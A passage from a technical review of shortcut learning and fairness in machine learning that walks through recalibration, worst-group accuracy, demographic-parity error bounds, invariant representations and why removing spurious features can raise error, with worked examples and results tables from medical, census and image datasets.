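Kina and Petersen trace the failure to calibration. If a model is calibrated within a group, its average score there equals the group's base rate. They cite Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt's result that standard training tends to produce calibration within each group without requiring it. If half of all patients are ill, the base rate in the drain data is 75% among patients with a drain and 25% among the rest. The network therefore learns a different baseline score for each group, and a patient with a drain scores higher than a patient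 without one whose lungs look identical.

Those scores are right on average for patients like the ones in the training data, but they become wrong when the base rates change. On a test where half of each group is ill, scores for patients with drains are too high and scores for patients without them are too low. Kina and Petersen found this pattern in a network built on MedImageInsight, a large model already trained on medical images.

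Their remedy is to calibrate both groups to the same base rate. A standard formula converts a score r from the group's own base rate π_g to a common base rate π*:

new score = (π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − r)]

With a common base rate π* of 50%, a patient with a drain and a score of 0.80 gets a new score of 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.40) = 0.57. A patient without a drain and a score of 0.60 gets 1.20 / (1.20 + 0.27) = 0.82, and now ranks higher. The choice of π* does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

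Kina and Petersen fitted a separate calibration curve to the validation data for each group, weighted so that ill and healthy patients counted equally. They compared methods by the harmonic mean of the aligned and misaligned AUROCs, which is low if either one is low. Recalibration raised this mean from 0.37 to 0.73. An adversarial method that trains the network to remove information about the drain reached 0.68, and retraining only the network's last layer reached 0.56. Recalibration also did best on a second collection of X-rays.

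The correction was less exact on networks that used large pretrained models. With MedImageInsight, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.73 on aligned cases and rose from 0.64 to 0.89 on misaligned ones. The method had overcorrected, making the misaligned cases easier than the aligned ones.

Recalibration also requires knowing each patient's group when the model makes its prediction. A drain is easy to see, but if the shortcut were race, a hospital would have to record each patient's race and apply a different calibration curve to each group, instead of deleting that column. Equal base rates may also be the wrong target. In the cardiovascular cohort described earlier, Black patients had a higher rate of events than white patients, so calibrating both groups to a rate in between would understate the risk for Black patients and overstate it for white patients.

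### Average and worst-group accuracy

An average score can hide a shortcut, so researchers need another measure, usually worst-group accuracy. They divide the test data into groups by label and spurious feature, compute the accuracy in each, and report the lowest. A network that relies on the shortcut does badly in the groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so its worst-group accuracy is low even if those groups are rare.

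Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. They put most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. They also used the CelebA hair task, in which blond men are the rare group.

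Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average loss of standard training with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over models: the largest, over groups g, of the average loss in g

At first the new objective made little difference on CelebA. The networks were large enough to memorise every training image, including the rare ones, so the training loss was close to zero in every group, leaving little room for improvement. The method worked once Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalising large weights.

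Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a remedy that needs less computation. They trained a network in the standard way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
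|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, no extra regularisation | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Standard (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

In both studies, the methods that most improved worst-group accuracy lowered average accuracy by three to four points. Kirichenko and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data when computing averages, so a gain in a rare group adds little to the average. This is the expected pattern if the old average was inflated. They also tested a standard network on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network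 had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Even so, the lost accuracy consisted of correct answers about particular people. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training data, so their gain of at least 41 points adds only about 0.4 points to the average. The average fell by 4.0 points, so accuracy among everyone else must have fallen by about 4.4 points. Calling that accuracy unreal means saying that the network was right about those people partly because of their gender, and would have been wrong if gender and hair colour had been related differently.

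Average accuracy does not always fall, either. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with a penalty on large weights, group DRO beat standard training both on average (96.6% against 95.7%) and in the worst group (84.6% against 21.3%). How a network is trained can affect its average accuracy as much as whether it uses the shortcut.

### What newer studies find

The original experiments tested these methods under good conditions, with many examples from the rare groups and labels showing which group each validation image belonged to. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong, so it needs no group labels for the training images. But in the comparison that *SAGE* (2026) presents, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls from 81.1% to 40.6%, about what standard training achieves, when the validation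 images have no group labels either.

Delzer and Bender made the task harder by allowing only 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. On a version of the CelebA hair task, they measured accuracy averaged equally over the groups and accuracy on the worst group. Standard training reached 72.7% on average and 38.2% on the worst group, last-layer retraining reached 73.1% and 35.8%, and group DRO reached 73.0% and 39.4%. Having only two validation images per rare group also made it hard to tell which version of a model was best.

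Part of this failure comes from the design of the study. To treat all methods alike, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues use separate images. The network classified all 32 of those already-seen images correctly, so retraining had almost nothing to correct. They also applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, instead of using it from the start. On a medical dataset with 93 training images in the smallest group, last-layer retraining raised the average over groups from 72.5% to 82.7%.

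The most successful method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, reached 79.1% on the same hair task and 94.5% on the squares. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, then a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have.

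*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) provides the clearest support for the view in a medical task with a sensitive attribute. Müller and Berens trained networks to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on X-rays selected so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. They tested the networks on CheXpert's standard test set, a balanced set, and an inverted set in which the relation between sex and disease was reversed.

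| Training | Standard test set | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

*AUROC for pleural effusion.*

Removing the shortcut raised the score even on the standard test set. This set lacks the strong relation between sex and disease that Müller and Berens had created in the training data, so it is a shifted test, on which a network does better by not relying on sex. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that removing a shortcut should lower an in-distribution score.

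If the lost accuracy came only from a shortcut, the loss should disappear on a test where the shortcut does not help, but in some studies it remains. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted people's ages from photographs, with race as the shortcut, and aimed to test all combinations of age and race evenly. With standard training, the average error was 7.39 years overall and 9.19 years in the racial group with the largest error. These errors were 7.43 and 9.02 years with group DRO, and 7.97 and 9.69 years with adversarial training to remove race. Adversarial training also had a higher overall error than standard training in the study's three other tasks, predicting temperature, poverty and the running time of computer programs.

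The loss is larger in a language task where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a shortcut to the answer "contradicts". *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, in its worst group fell from 62% with standard training to 38% with last-layer retraining and to 35% with LEACE, a method that erases what a linear model could read from the representation. Neither method changed the result much for RoBERTa, a related model. The worst group contained only 87 sentence pairs, but the loss of a shortcut does not easily explain the BERT results, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer in that group.

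### When a spurious cue is stable

The main objection to this view is that a spurious feature may be reliable where people use the model. A lower score there is a real loss, even if the feature would fail elsewhere. Eastwood and colleagues (2023) make this case in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, using Colored MNIST. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time. Colour gives it only 10% of the time in the test data, so anyone who knows to reverse the colour cue would be right 90% of the time.

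Their method learns how to use colour in the new setting without any new labels:

1. A model that uses only shape guesses the labels of the new images.
2. A second model learns to predict those guesses from colour.
3. A formula corrects the second model for the mistakes in the guesses.
4. The method combines the predictions from shape and colour.

Suppose the shape model is right 75% of the time in each class and assigns 70% of the red digits to the first class. The correction gives (0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.90, so 90% of red digits really belong to that class. If shape alone gives a red digit a 75% chance of belonging to the class, the odds from shape are 3 to 1, and the odds from color are 9 to 1. When the classes are equally common, these multiply to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%.

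In the experiment, standard training was 27.9% accurate on the test data. A well-known method that discards unstable cues reached 69.7%, and the new method reached 70.6% without its colour step. With that step, the new method reached 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled data from the new setting. Discarding colour therefore gave up about 18 points of real, achievable accuracy.

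The proof behind the method requires that shape relates to the label in the same way in both settings, and that shape and colour are independent among images with the same label. Eastwood and colleagues found that the method can still work when the second condition fails. Its benefits were smaller on more natural images. After training on other styles, it recognised objects in sketches with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 69.7% without adaptation and 65.4% for standard training. On a medical dataset, well-tuned methods all performed about the same.

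The objection also applies to Kina and Petersen's formula. A hospital could use each group's actual base rate among its own patients instead of one common base rate. If those rates matched the training data, the formula would leave the scores unchanged, and equalising the rates would only make the predictions worse.

Defenders of the view can reply that nobody can tell from an in-distribution score whether a cue is stable. Checking requires data from the place of use, and a model that relies on the cue without that check risks the 27.9% result. Stability is also not enough to justify relying on a cue. Drains probably accompany collapsed lungs in almost every hospital, yet a detector that relies on them still misses the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. The reply is much weaker when a cue is both stable and relevant to the decision. If a disease really is more common in one sex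 at the hospital using the model, a model that ignores sex can make more mistakes about the patients there, and correcting the test will not remove those mistakes.

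## The view that removal discards real information

On this view, a sensitive attribute can carry real information about an outcome, and a model that loses this information predicts the outcome less accurately. This can happen even when a disease is equally common in two groups, if the same symptom indicates a higher risk in one group than in the other.

How much accuracy a model loses depends on how the sensitive information is removed. Deleting a column removes only the predictive information that the other inputs lack, which may be none. Making the predictions independent of the attribute can reduce accuracy much more. When the groups' base rates differ, this requirement causes errors even in a model that could otherwise predict every label correctly.

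### What deleting a column costs

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A label that is equally likely to be positive or negative has one bit of uncertainty, and a label that is certain has none. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average number of bits by which knowing the inputs X reduces uncertainty about the label Y. If A is the sensitive attribute, the chain rule splits what X and A reveal together into two parts:

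I(Y; X, A) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; A | X)

The first term is the information the other inputs still provide after a developer deletes A. The second is the information A adds when X is already known, which is all the information lost by deleting A.

Suppose a hospital sees equal numbers of patients from two groups, all with the same sign on a scan. In the first group, 80% of these patients have the disease, and in the second, 40% do. A model given each patient's group makes the fewest errors by flagging everyone in the first group and no one in the second. It is wrong about 20% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 30% on average. Without the group, the estimated risk is 60% for every patient, so the model makes the fewest errors by flagging them all. The average error rises to 40%, because the error in the second group rises from 40% to 60% while the error in the first stays at 20%. Removing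 the group also raises the average uncertainty about whether a patient has the disease from 0.85 to 0.97 bits, a loss of 0.12 bits of information per patient.

Losing information can worsen a model's calibration within each group without changing its decisions or accuracy. If the two risks were 80% and 60%, the best model would flag everyone and have a 30% error rate, whether or not group membership was an input. Without that input, however, it would assign every patient a risk of 70%, which is too low for one group and too high for the other.

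Deleting group membership from the inputs does not reduce accuracy if people who match on the other inputs have the same risk in both groups. It also does not reduce accuracy if the group can be fully determined from the other inputs, but then the information has not been removed and the model can still use it. The lung function results described earlier, where body measurements partly replaced race, fall between these two cases.

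The chain rule describes the best possible predictor, which can ignore a useless column. A model trained on limited data may instead fit chance patterns in that column and predict less accurately. *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026) reports that leaving out race substantially improved the predictions and the fairness between groups of nearly all the models tested. Leaving out sex made little difference.

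Removing race from a model can also narrow the gap in false positive rates between groups. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, removing race barely changed the best model's AUROC, but the model's false positive rate fell from 56.9% to 47.5% for Black patients and rose from 30.1% to 31.9% for white patients. The loss of information is therefore not a general reason to include race.

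The case for including race is stronger when race is a proxy for causes of disease that are missing from medical records. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, a study of lung cancer screening, gives the example of environmental factors, which doctors cannot easily measure in a clinic. Removing race and ethnicity from the screening model made it miscalibrated and substantially reduced the number of African Americans eligible for screening. The study's estimates of life-years gained from screening assume that the model with race is accurate for everyone, but there was too little data to confirm this for Asian and Hispanic Americans.

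Including race and ethnicity in a model of advanced breast cancer risk did not help every group equally. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* reports that the model was well calibrated in every group when it included race and ethnicity. Without them, it overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. Including them placed more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer in the higher risk categories, but fewer of the Asian and white women who would develop it.

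### Predicting the return of colorectal cancer

Patients need follow-up tests after colorectal cancer surgery in case the cancer returns, and a risk model can help decide how often to test. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared models with and without race and ethnicity on the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California. The cancer returned within three years in 11.2% of patients. They flagged patients whose predicted risk was above 5%. They set the threshold low because they judged missing a recurrence to be far worse than an unnecessary test.

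| Group | Cancer returned | Recurrences missed, with race | Recurrences missed, without race | False alarms, with race | False alarms, without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 7.9% | 3.1% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 75.7% | 70.0% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 1.6% | 10.0% | 81.9% | 64.4% |

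*Missed recurrences are a share of the patients whose cancer returned, and false alarms a share of the others.*

Overall, the AUROC was 0.75 with or without race, and the share of missed recurrences was almost the same (7.3% and 7.2%). The effect of omitting race is visible only in the results by group. A model without race cannot take account of the lower recurrence rate among white patients, so it flags more of them and fewer other patients. It therefore misses fewer recurrences among white patients but raises more false alarms, and the reverse is true in every other group.

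Omitting race also affected calibration, most clearly for Black patients. Their calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, rose from 1.09 with race to 1.51 without it. A slope of 1.51 means the predicted risks were too close together, too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones.

Which model is fairer depends on which error matters more. The gap in missed recurrences between the best-served and worst-served groups was 8.9 percentage points without race and 7.6 with it. For false alarms, the gap was 5.6 points without race and 17.8 with it. Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, which fits their concern about missed recurrences. But the model without race had a slightly higher overall net benefit (65.4% against 64.6%), a measure that weighs the recurrences caught against the false alarms. Its net benefit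 was higher for white and Black patients and lower for the other two groups.

Some of these differences involve very few patients. Only about 60 of the 490 Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence within three years, so the difference between missing 1.6% and 10.0% amounts to about five patients. The study identified recurrences from patterns of health care use, and errors in those labels could affect the comparison between groups.

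### Why equal prediction rates cost more

If this model could predict exactly whose cancer would return from its other inputs, omitting race would not make it less accurate. Requiring demographic parity would still make it less accurate, because the cancer returns more often in some groups than in others.

Zhao and Gordon proved a minimum for this cost. Let π₀ and π₁ be the base rates of two groups, and let err₀ and err₁ be the shares of each group that a classifier gets wrong. If the classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

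err₀ + err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

The result holds for any classifier, however its developers trained it and whatever its inputs. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let q be the share of people the classifier flags, which parity makes the same in both groups.
2. In the first group, q differs from π₀ only because of mistakes. Each false positive raises the number flagged above the number of true cases by one, and each false negative lowers it by one. So q − π₀ equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives.
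3. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, and a sum of two positive numbers is at least as large as their difference. So err₀ ≥ |q − π₀|, and in the same way err₁ ≥ |q − π₁|.
4. Going from π₀ to π₁ by way of q is at least as far as going directly, so the two errors add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|.

Suppose 30 out of 100 applicants in one group and 10 out of 100 in another would repay a loan, and a bank knows which ones. Without a parity rule, it makes no mistakes. If it must approve both groups at the same rate and chooses 20%, it refuses 10 people in the first group who would have repaid and approves 10 in the second who would not. The error rate is 10% in each group, and the two rates add up to the difference in base rates, 20 percentage points.

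Any approval rate between 10% and 30% gives the same sum of error rates, but the rate chosen determines how the errors are split between the groups. Approving 30% of each group causes no errors in the first group and a 20% error rate in the second, while approving 10% does the reverse. Whatever the rate, at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. Approval rates outside this range give a larger sum. For example, if the bank approves no one, the error rates are 30% and 10%.

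Approximate parity requires a smaller loss of accuracy than exact parity. Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the difference in approval rates. If the bank approves 25% of the first group and 15% of the second, the minimum is 20 − 10 = 10 points, which it can reach with a 5% error rate in each group.

The same limit has a version in bits. As Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund (2024), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness*, state it, a representation Z that reveals nothing about A can hold at most H(Y | A) bits about the label, where H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains about the label when A is known. The chain rule explains why:

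I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; Y | A) = I(Z; Y | A) ≤ H(Y | A)

With equal numbers of applicants from each group, the uncertainty about whether an applicant would repay is 0.72 bits, or 0.68 bits once the group is known. A representation that determined the label would hold all 0.72 bits of information about it, while one that hides the group can hold at most 0.68. The difference is I(Y; A), the information that the group by itself gives about the label. Better inputs cannot raise this limit, though they can make up for a deleted column.

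### When the bound gives no guidance

If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero, and a perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity. An imperfect classifier may still have to give up accuracy to satisfy it. Suppose 40% of each of two groups are ill, and a scan shows exactly who is ill in the first group but reveals nothing in the second. The most accurate policy is to flag the 40% who are ill in the first group and no one in the second, which gives error rates of 0% and 40%. Under parity, the best option is to flag a random 40% of the second group as well, which raises that group's error rate to 48%. This loss is not part of the theorem's bound. It occurs because the scan is more informative for the first group than for the second.

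The bound also does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If the bank has 900 applicants from the first group and 100 from the second, approving 30% of each produces only 20 mistakes among 1,000 people. Overall accuracy is 98%, although the smaller group has an error rate of 20%.

A third limitation is that many models already make more errors than the bound requires. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under exact parity the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 19.7%. Without any constraint, the network's error rates added up to 27.5%, so the theorem alone does not imply that parity would make it less accurate.

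They then added an adversary trained to predict gender from the representation. With a fairly strong penalty, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times stronger reduced the gap only to 2.8 points but raised the error to 20.1%. The minimum sum of errors differs by only 0.4 points between these two networks, but the actual sum rose by 6.5 points, from 29.5% to 36.0%, so the theorem does not explain most of the increase.

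Finally, the theorem counts any disagreement with the recorded label as an error, so if the records are biased, some of these errors may be better answers than the labels.

### Two kinds of invariance

Fair representation learning erases the attribute from the representation, usually by aiming for marginal invariance, which means the representation has the same distribution in every group. Predictions made from such a representation satisfy demographic parity, so the bound applies to them. Class-conditional invariance requires the distributions to match only among people with the same label, and the resulting predictions satisfy equalized odds instead.

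Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, show why class-conditional invariance avoids the bound. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, each the same in both groups. A group with base rate π then has a flagged share of π × t + (1 − π) × f, and the difference between the groups is

(π₀ − π₁) × (t − f)

For the detector in the opening hospital example, this is (0.40 − 0.20) × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.14, the 14-point difference between the shares of men and women it flagged. For a perfect classifier, t is 1 and f is 0, so the difference in flagged shares equals the difference in base rates. Equalized odds therefore permits a perfect classifier, and under it the difference in flagged shares never exceeds the difference in base rates.

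To train such a representation, Zhao and colleagues use two adversaries. One is trained to predict the group of people with a positive label, and the other is trained to do the same for people with a negative label. The difference in base rates doesn't help either adversary tell the groups apart, so training doesn't push the network to hide that difference.

The same formula shows why a useful model cannot have both kinds of invariance. If the base rates differ and the flagged shares are equal, then t must equal f, so the model flags ill and healthy people at the same rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the general result that a score satisfying both conditions when base rates differ carries no information about the label.

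They also show that each condition conflicts with calibration. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, whereas marginal invariance requires the groups' averages to be the same. If equalized odds holds across the whole range of scores, only a score that predicts perfectly can be calibrated in both groups.

Class-conditional invariance can also discard useful information. Suppose men with a disease tend to have more severe cases than women, but the label records only who is ill. The representation must then have the same distribution for ill men and ill women. The same values therefore stand for different degrees of severity in the two groups, and a doctor could no longer rely on them to judge how urgent a case is.

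### Seven tasks compared

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To make the base rates differ more, they removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate. After several better-known methods failed to hide patients' sex in the X-rays, they enforced invariance with fair normalising flows, which transform the data reversibly.

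| Task and sensitive attribute | Base rates | AUROC, standard | AUROC, marginal | AUROC, class-conditional | Odds gap, standard | Odds gap, marginal | Odds gap, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult), sex | 6%, 31% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| High-level job (Dutch census), sex | 20%, 62% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| High crime rate in a community, racial composition | 15%, 69% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
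| Credit default (Taiwan), sex | 12%, 25% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 24%, 54% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-ray), sex | 21%, 31% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray), sex | 8%, 16% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

*The odds gap measures how far the groups' true and false positive rates differ; 0 means equalized odds. Base rates are for the training data, except for fluid in the lungs, where they are for the test data.*

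The contrast is clearest in the Dutch census data. Under marginal invariance, separate classifiers could hardly tell men from women by the representation, with an AUROC of 0.52 compared with 0.77 after standard training. The model also predicted high-level jobs for men and women at nearly the same rate, with the gap falling from 30 percentage points to 1. But it did this by making different mistakes in each group, which raised the odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 64%.

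On the same data, class-conditional invariance lowered AUROC by 0.01, and accuracy was 81%. A classifier could still predict sex from the representation with an AUROC of 0.68, mostly because men were much more likely to have a high-level job. Among people with the same label, the AUROC for sex fell from 0.77 to 0.56. Standard training had therefore encoded more about sex than the task required, and removing the excess caused almost no loss in performance. This limits the view that removal discards real information, because some of the discarded information has little use.

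The comparison of odds gaps is less reliable than the comparison of AUROC. The paper also lists individual training runs, in which class-conditional invariance does worse than in the main results. On the Dutch data, these runs have an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87 and an odds gap of 0.06 or 0.07, still much better than under marginal invariance. On the Adult data, the odds gap is between 0.41 and 0.48, compared with 0.08 in the main results, and is no better than under marginal invariance. The odds gaps on the crime data are also unreliable, because one group has fewer than 80 test examples.

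The gaps also depend on the score threshold for a positive prediction. On the Adult data, raising this threshold to 0.5 reduced the odds gap under marginal invariance from 0.40 to 0.06. At that threshold, the model predicted a high income for very few people in either group, so the groups could not differ much.

### The cost to calibration

Marginal invariance made calibration worse in every task. On the Dutch data, the average predicted chance of a high-level job was 22 percentage points too high for women and 22 points too low for men. Even with standard training, predictions for women were 12 points too high on average, because none of the models had sex as an input and the other inputs only partly revealed it.

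The Adult data illustrate the other implication of the chain rule. Sex was not an input, but a relationship column distinguished husbands from wives, and classifiers could identify sex from the standard network with an AUROC of 0.93. The average calibration error differed between men and women by 2 points, compared with 22 points in the Dutch data. Enforcing marginal invariance raised the difference to 23 points because it removed the information about sex that the relationship column had provided.

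Class-conditional invariance harmed calibration less in most tasks, but it did not avoid the problem. The difference in calibration error was 15 points on the Adult data and 23 points on the Dutch data, where standard training produced almost the same difference.

In the X-ray tasks, removing information about sex lowered AUROC by only about 0.01, but it again did more harm to calibration. For fluid in the lungs, the difference in calibration error between men and women rose from 1 percentage point to 10 under marginal invariance and to 7 under class-conditional invariance. Under marginal invariance, predicted risks were about 7 points too high for women and 3 points too low for men. A hospital that used the scores only to rank patients might not notice, but one that treated everyone above a fixed risk would treat too many women and too few men.

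The small loss in AUROC does not show that removing sex completely would also cause only a small loss. Classifiers could still recover sex from the marginally invariant representations with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues also selected only versions of the X-ray models that kept at least 90% of the standard model's AUROC on validation data, which ruled out any version with a very large loss. The base rates were closer together than in most of the tabular tasks, so the minimum loss in accuracy required for parity was smaller.

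The X-ray results also differ from the Dutch ones in that marginal invariance reduced the odds gap. For fluid in the lungs, the model with standard training flagged men 15 percentage points more often than women, and the odds gap was 0.10. A medium-strength penalty reduced the difference in flagged shares to 7 points and the odds gap to 0.02. The strongest penalty reduced the difference to 1 point, but the odds gap rose to 0.05. These results suggest that the standard model exaggerated the difference between men and women, and that reducing it helped until the penalty began to remove a real difference in how common the condition was.

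### When base rates change

Base rates may also change after training, for instance when a disease becomes more common in one group. Class-conditional invariance still holds after such a change if ill people and healthy people in each group otherwise look the same as before, but marginal invariance does not, because a group's overall distribution depends on what share of its members are ill.

Parikh and colleagues confirmed this by training models on groups with equal base rates and testing them on groups with different ones. Under marginal invariance, the difference in flagged shares rose from 2 to 19 percentage points. Under class-conditional invariance, the odds gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03, but the difference in flagged shares rose from 1 to 32 points. A developer who wants demographic parity therefore cannot rely on a representation that achieved it in training.

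### How much of the loss parity requires

A further experiment on the Dutch data separates the performance lost by equalizing predictions from the performance lost by making the representation invariant. Parikh and colleagues left the standard network unchanged and adjusted only its final scores so that their distribution was the same for men and women. As under marginal invariance, men and women then received positive predictions at almost the same rate, and their calibration errors differed by 44 points. But the AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.71 when the whole representation had to match and 0.90 after standard training.

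Making the scores independent of sex thus accounted for about 0.08 of the lost AUROC. The other 0.11 came from requiring every internal value the network used to be independent of sex too, which is not necessary for equal prediction rates.

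## The view that the loss comes from how models learn

Deleting an input that the other inputs already determine can make a trained network less accurate, even though the best possible predictor would lose no accuracy. Many different rules fit the limited number of examples the network is trained on, and deleting an input can change which rule it learns.

This explanation goes back to *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020), which proved that removing a spurious feature can raise a model's error even without the two causes that earlier research had identified. The first is that the core features may be too noisy or too few to determine the label, so that even an optimal model needs the spurious feature. The second is that removal may damage the core features, as can happen when a representation must hide an attribute whose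 groups have different base rates. Khani and Liang's mathematical model excludes both causes, because the core features determine the label and the spurious feature exactly, and removal deletes only the column with the spurious feature.

### One training example, two rules

Their simplest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂. The label and the spurious feature are

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

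where α is a fixed number. The training data consist of a single example with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. It contains no information about the effect of z₂.

Both models are linear, and infinitely many sets of weights fit one example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the minimum-norm solution, the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, because gradient descent converges to it in this kind of problem.

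The core model uses only z₁ and z₂. To fit the example, its weight on z₁ must be 2. Its weight on z₂ could be anything, and 0 gives the smallest sum of squared weights. The core model therefore predicts 2z₁.

The full model also uses s. To fit the example, its weights on z₁ and s must add up to 2. Putting all the weight on z₁ gives a sum of squared weights of 4, while splitting it evenly gives 1 + 1 = 2, the minimum. The full model therefore predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

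On a new case, the core model is wrong by 2z₂ and the full model by (2 − α)z₂. Removing s raises the error whenever |α − 2| < 2, or when α is between 0 and 4. If α is 2, the full model is right about every case. If α is 3, removing s doubles the error, and if α is −1, removing s cuts the error by a third.

By using s, the full model in effect makes an assumption about z₂, which never varies in its training data. The training example provides no evidence for or against this assumption.

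### When removal raises the error

The general condition separates what the training examples cover from what they do not. Write the true weights of the label as θ and those of the spurious feature as β, so that y = θᵀz and s = βᵀz. Let Π be the projection onto the directions in which the training inputs vary, and I − Π the projection onto the unseen directions. The full model then gives s the weight

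w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

This weight is large when s and the label are closely related in the seen directions. Let Σ describe how the test inputs vary, and define

U = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ

V = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β

U measures how far s and the label move together in the unseen directions, and V measures how much s varies there. Khani and Liang proved a condition that amounts to this: removing s raises the error exactly when

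w²V < 2wU

The condition requires s and the label to be related in the same direction in the unseen part of the data as in the seen part, and the weight on s to be small enough that the model doesn't overshoot. In the two-feature example, w is 1. If z₂ has a variance of 1 in the test data, U is 2α and V is α², so the condition becomes α² < 4α, which again holds when α is between 0 and 4.

Σ can differ between groups, so removing the same feature can harm one group and help another. Suppose we add a third core feature, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and again only z₁ is nonzero in the one training example. The core model predicts 2z₁ and the full model predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. For people who differ only in z₂, the full model is exactly right, and removing s creates an error of 2z₂. For people who differ only in z₃, removing s halves the error from 4z₃ to 2z₃.

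### Why balanced data give no guarantee

Developers often try to prevent shortcuts by collecting data in which the cue s is unrelated to the label. But the weight on s depends on how s and the label are related after accounting for the other inputs, and balancing the data this way does not control that.

Khani and Liang illustrate this with four core features, where y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. One training example has z₁ = 1 and the other has z₂ = 1, with the other core features at zero. Both examples have s = 1, but the first has label 1 and the second has label 0, so s alone does not help to predict the label. The minimum-norm model still gives s a weight of 1/3, because this lets it fit both examples with a smaller weight norm.

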